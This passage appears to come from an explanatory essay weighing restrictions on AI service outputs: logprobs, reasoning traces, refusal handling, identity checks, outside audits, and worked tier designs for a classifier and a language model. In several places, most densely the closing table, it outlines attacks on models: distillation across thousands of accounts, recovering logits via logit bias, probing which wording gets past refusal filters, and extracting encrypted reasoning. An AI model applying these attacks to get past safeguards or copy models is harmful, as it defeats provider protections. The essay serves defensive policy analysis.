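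Developers also have to write code to handle refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that watches only for errors will miss it. The developer must remove or reword the message that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation. When a request is refused because it appears to be an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, Anthropic recommends no substitute model, so the developer has to change the prompt.

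A block can baffle customers. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that simple requests, such as changing a setting from true to false, produced a message saying that Anthropic's usage policy had blocked them. This is a single report from April, before the distillation filter, and the fault may have been in Cursor's software. Giving a specific reason and a request number with a refusal, as Anthropic's API now does, at least lets the customer and the provider find the cause.

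It would be fairer if the provider automatically refunded the charge when a review overturns a refusal. The provider could also waive the first few charges each month. A customer with an occasional false alarm would then pay nothing, while someone making 16,000 attempts from one account would pay for nearly all of them. An attacker with thousands of accounts would get the waiver on each one, so the provider should limit it to accounts with some history.

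### The case for anonymous access

People ask AI services about illnesses, debts, crimes and their employers. A provider that checks identity can link each question to a name, and a thief, a court or a future owner of the company may get the records. The newest models can increase this risk when their providers require data to be kept. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from Claude Fable 5.2 for 30 days, and customers can't opt out without its express permission. Records without names reveal less, although the questions may still identify someone.

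The risk is greater for people whose government might punish them for what they ask. A dissident may have good reason not to give a foreign company a passport scan. Other people don't have a passport, or have documents that the provider's checking service doesn't accept.

Researchers sometimes need anonymity too. If a provider recognises an evaluator's account, it can give that account better answers than other customers get, so someone checking for silent downgrades has to look like an ordinary customer. Other researchers test for weaknesses that the provider may not want to hear about. If outside researchers had needed approval to test encrypted reasoning, the weakness they found might have stayed open longer.

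### The case for identity checks

Without identity checks, a banned user may be able to return by opening another account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Closing a single account may achieve little at that scale, though the total covers all kinds of violation and includes an unknown number of repeat offenders.

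People can also use anonymous accounts to harm others. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse ranging from a network of fake dating apps meant to defraud users to surveillance systems for finding and monitoring dissidents. The surveillance example is a reason both to allow anonymous access and to restrict it, since the people who most need anonymity may also be the targets of other anonymous users.

A service can apply some rules only if it knows who its customers are, such as Anthropic's September 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that Anthropic expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Within hours, Zhipu offered the affected customers free tokens and software for switching to its own model. A rule based on identity can therefore give a competitor new customers, even if it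 also makes copying harder.

Identity checks are easier to justify for access to something dangerous or very valuable than for ordinary text. A provider can make bans last while learning less about its users. For example, an independent company could check someone's documents and give them one code for each AI service. The provider would see the code but not the name, and a ban would apply to the code. The person could still lend or sell the code, and the checking company would hold sensitive records, but neither company would have both the person's name and their questions.

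In October 2026, Anthropic introduced customer profiles, which could serve a similar purpose for resellers. A company that resells access or runs a platform can create a profile for each end customer, and Anthropic can then restrict that profile instead of the whole company. The amount of privacy this gives depends on what the reseller puts in the profile.

### What auditors can't do with queries

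Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders can't judge a model properly through queries alone. With the parameters, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, study the model's internal workings, and fine-tune it to see whether safety training has only suppressed a dangerous ability. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents about how the developer built and tested the model.

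Like the earlier tests for adversarial examples, a black-box audit can prove that a fault exists, but an audit that finds no faults is poor evidence that there are none.

Public logprobs give a student or a journalist the little detail needed to check whether a model has changed. A formal auditor needs far more than logprobs and can sign a contract to get it, but a student or a journalist may never get one. Removing logprobs from the public API therefore ends these informal checks without making formal audits any easier.

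Casper and colleagues propose ways to give auditors deep access without leaking the model's parameters, including supervised work on the developer's premises and legal penalties for disclosure. An auditor's software could also run on the provider's computers, with the provider checking any data that leaves them, so that the auditor gets the gradients but not the parameters.

Current schemes mostly give approved users access to more capable or less restricted models. Anthropic, for instance, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, such as the one for cybersecurity. This helps defenders test their own systems, but it doesn't give them the access to parameters that Casper and colleagues have in mind.

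Another problem is that the provider chooses who qualifies. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for an alleged breach of contract. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models, including on safety topics such as self-harm. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify. A competitor is not a neutral auditor, but it may be one of the few organisations able to find certain faults. An outside panel could decide such cases more credibly than the company under examination.

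### Whether open models make restrictions pointless

Critics can object that restrictions burden customers for nothing if anyone can download a similar model's parameters for free. A rival can train on the reasoning of such an open-weight model, and an attacker can study its parameters without anyone watching. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. That estimate is now a year old, and the gap varies by skill.

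The usual reply is that restrictions protect the newest model's capabilities until open models catch up. Suppose a rival would need one month after release to copy a model without restrictions and five months with them. If open models catch up after three months, the restrictions eliminate the rival's two-month head start over them. If open models take nine months, the restrictions cut that head start from eight months to four. If open models catch up within a month, the restrictions achieve nothing against this rival.

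The delay also depends partly on the restrictions themselves. According to The Tribune, a US government centre judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and found that it could build complete exploits. If Zhipu took those skills from American models, as Anthropic claims, then weak restrictions helped create the open model that now makes restrictions seem pointless. Anthropic's claim is unproven, so it gives reason to doubt the objection but doesn't refute it.

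The objection also applies to only some attacks. An attacker can't use a free model of equal ability to find out which patients were in a hospital's training data or to read a particular customer's hidden instructions. Such a model does make it easier to prepare images that fool a classifier, and withholding scores doesn't prevent that attack.

The best response is to let restrictions expire. A provider could test its older models against the best open ones every few months and relax the limits on any that no longer have a clear lead. It could then return those models' full reasoning, as long as this didn't reveal the methods behind a newer model.

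### First decision: a public moderation classifier

A company that runs an online marketplace might offer the model that screens its listing photos as a free public tool. Anyone could upload a picture without logging in and receive the exact probability that it shows nudity, a weapon or another banned subject.

1. **Outputs.** The tool returns five probabilities to six decimals. Small forums use them to decide which uploads to review, researchers measure errors with them, and sellers check photographs before posting.
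2. **Likeliest attacker.** This is probably a seller who wants to get a banned item past the filter. A thief could copy the model, but someone who only wants a photo filter can download one. The training photographs came from public listings, so membership inference would do little harm here.
3. **Cheapest attack.** The seller can alter a photograph on an open model and try it once. If that fails, they can refine it with the public tool's scores and send only the finished version to the marketplace. The marketplace's own rate limit never comes into play, because the search happens elsewhere.
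4. **Restriction.** Anonymous callers get only "allowed" or "not allowed", for up to 100 photographs a day per network address. Registered forums get probabilities in ten bands, and the company gives exact scores to a few researchers. It also compares new uploads with recent ones from all callers, on the public tool and the marketplace together.
5. **Users harmed.** Forums have to register or lose their review queues. Independent researchers can still count wrong labels but can't check calibration. Honest sellers no longer see how close a rejected photograph came to passing.
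6. **Sign that the choice was wrong.** The company should check random samples of accepted listings by hand before and after the change. With about 5,400 in each sample, a fall in banned items from 1% to 0.5% would be three times the standard error.

The daily limit is the weakest part. In the invented results from the earlier test, 1,000 label-only queries succeeded for 35% of photographs, compared with 70% when the service also returned scores. One address would need ten days to send that many queries, but ten addresses could do it in one day. If most banned items that get through do so on a single attempt, the scores weren't the problem, and the company should restore them and spend the money on adversarial training or human review.

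Registration could also fail if the attackers sign up as forums, because the company would then have made honest users register for no benefit. It can check for this by looking for registered accounts that send long runs of nearly identical photographs.

### Second decision: a language model with three tiers

A company might offer a general language model with free, paid and verified access. Its most likely serious attacker would be a rival or a reseller with thousands of accounts. The cheapest attack is to collect ordinary answers and rebuild the reasoning behind them, which cost Zhang and colleagues less than two cents per example even on a paid service.

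A daily cap on free accounts can't prevent this. At 50 requests a day, 24,000 free accounts could collect 1.2 million answers in one day, as many examples as the largest OpenThoughts collection. At ten requests a day, they would need five days. Lowering the cap would frustrate students and hobbyists long before it hindered the rival.

It can instead decide which model each tier gets:

| | Free | Paid | Verified |
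|---|---|---|---|
| Check at sign-up | E-mail address | Payment card | Company documents or official ID |
| Model | An older one that open models already match | The newest | The newest, with fewer blocks on approved work |
| Logprobs | 20 per token | None on the newest model | 20 per token |
| Logit bias | A list of banned words | A list of banned words | Full range, with no effect on reported logprobs |
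| Reasoning | Full, if it reveals no newer methods | Summary | Summary; full traces for auditors on the company's own computers |
| When a filter blocks a request | Reason and request number | The same, with a refund after a successful appeal | The same, and a named contact |

Free users get more detailed outputs than paying users because they use the older model, and a copy of it is worth little. This also keeps a nearly anonymous service available and gives outsiders a model they can examine. The newest model needs stronger protection, so users must be verified to get its logprobs, and auditors must be verified to see its full reasoning. In every tier, the reported logprobs ignore logit bias, so the old attack on the last layer still takes many queries.

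The arrangement still hurts some honest people. Someone who can't safely give a name can only use the older model. A small developer building an agent on the newest one can't read its full reasoning, and a company that needs logprobs has to wait for approval. The provider should publish how long approval takes and why it refuses people, because a slow or arbitrary process would make the verified tier favour large customers.

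Three measurements would show that the company had chosen badly:

- In the comparison described earlier, a student trained on the newest model's full reasoning does no better than one trained on an open model's.
- Verified accounts are 10% of all accounts and also 10% of those banned for copying. The documents aren't separating honest customers from copiers, unless the company is simply catching more of the copiers who verify.
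- Customers win a large share of their appeals against blocked requests. The filter is then too strict, whatever its average false positive rate.

The company should decide in advance what result would make it remove each restriction. Otherwise it may keep all of them, because a successful attack is visible and embarrassing, while honest customers put off by the restrictions leave quietly.

### Outputs, attacks and losses

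| Output | Attack it helps most | Restriction | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Label-only copying and searches for adversarial examples | Query limits and detection of similar inputs | Speed for customers with many similar items |
| Class probabilities | Copying small classifiers; fooling them; membership inference | Bands, or labels only for anonymous callers | Review thresholds, calibration checks and some research |
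| Logprobs | Recovering prompts; recovering the last layer when combined with logit bias | A short list that ignores logit bias | Scores for rare categories; with no list at all, an easy way to notice model changes |
| Logit bias | Recovering all the logits | A list of banned words, or separation from logprobs | Fine control over categories and wording |
| Embeddings | Recovering the text behind stolen embeddings | Controls on the database; added noise | Some search accuracy if the owner adds noise |
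| Text | Distillation and extraction of memorised passages | Account checks, output filters and detection of linked accounts | Privacy, and some harmless answers |
| Full reasoning | Distillation | Summaries, or altered traces | Fault-finding; altered traces may also contain worse answers |
| Encrypted reasoning | Moving it elsewhere to make a model reveal it | Checks on the conversation, account and model | Freedom to edit conversations and switch models |
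| Refusals and error messages | Testing which wording gets past a filter | Broad categories, charges and limits on repeated attempts | Money and time after a mistaken block |
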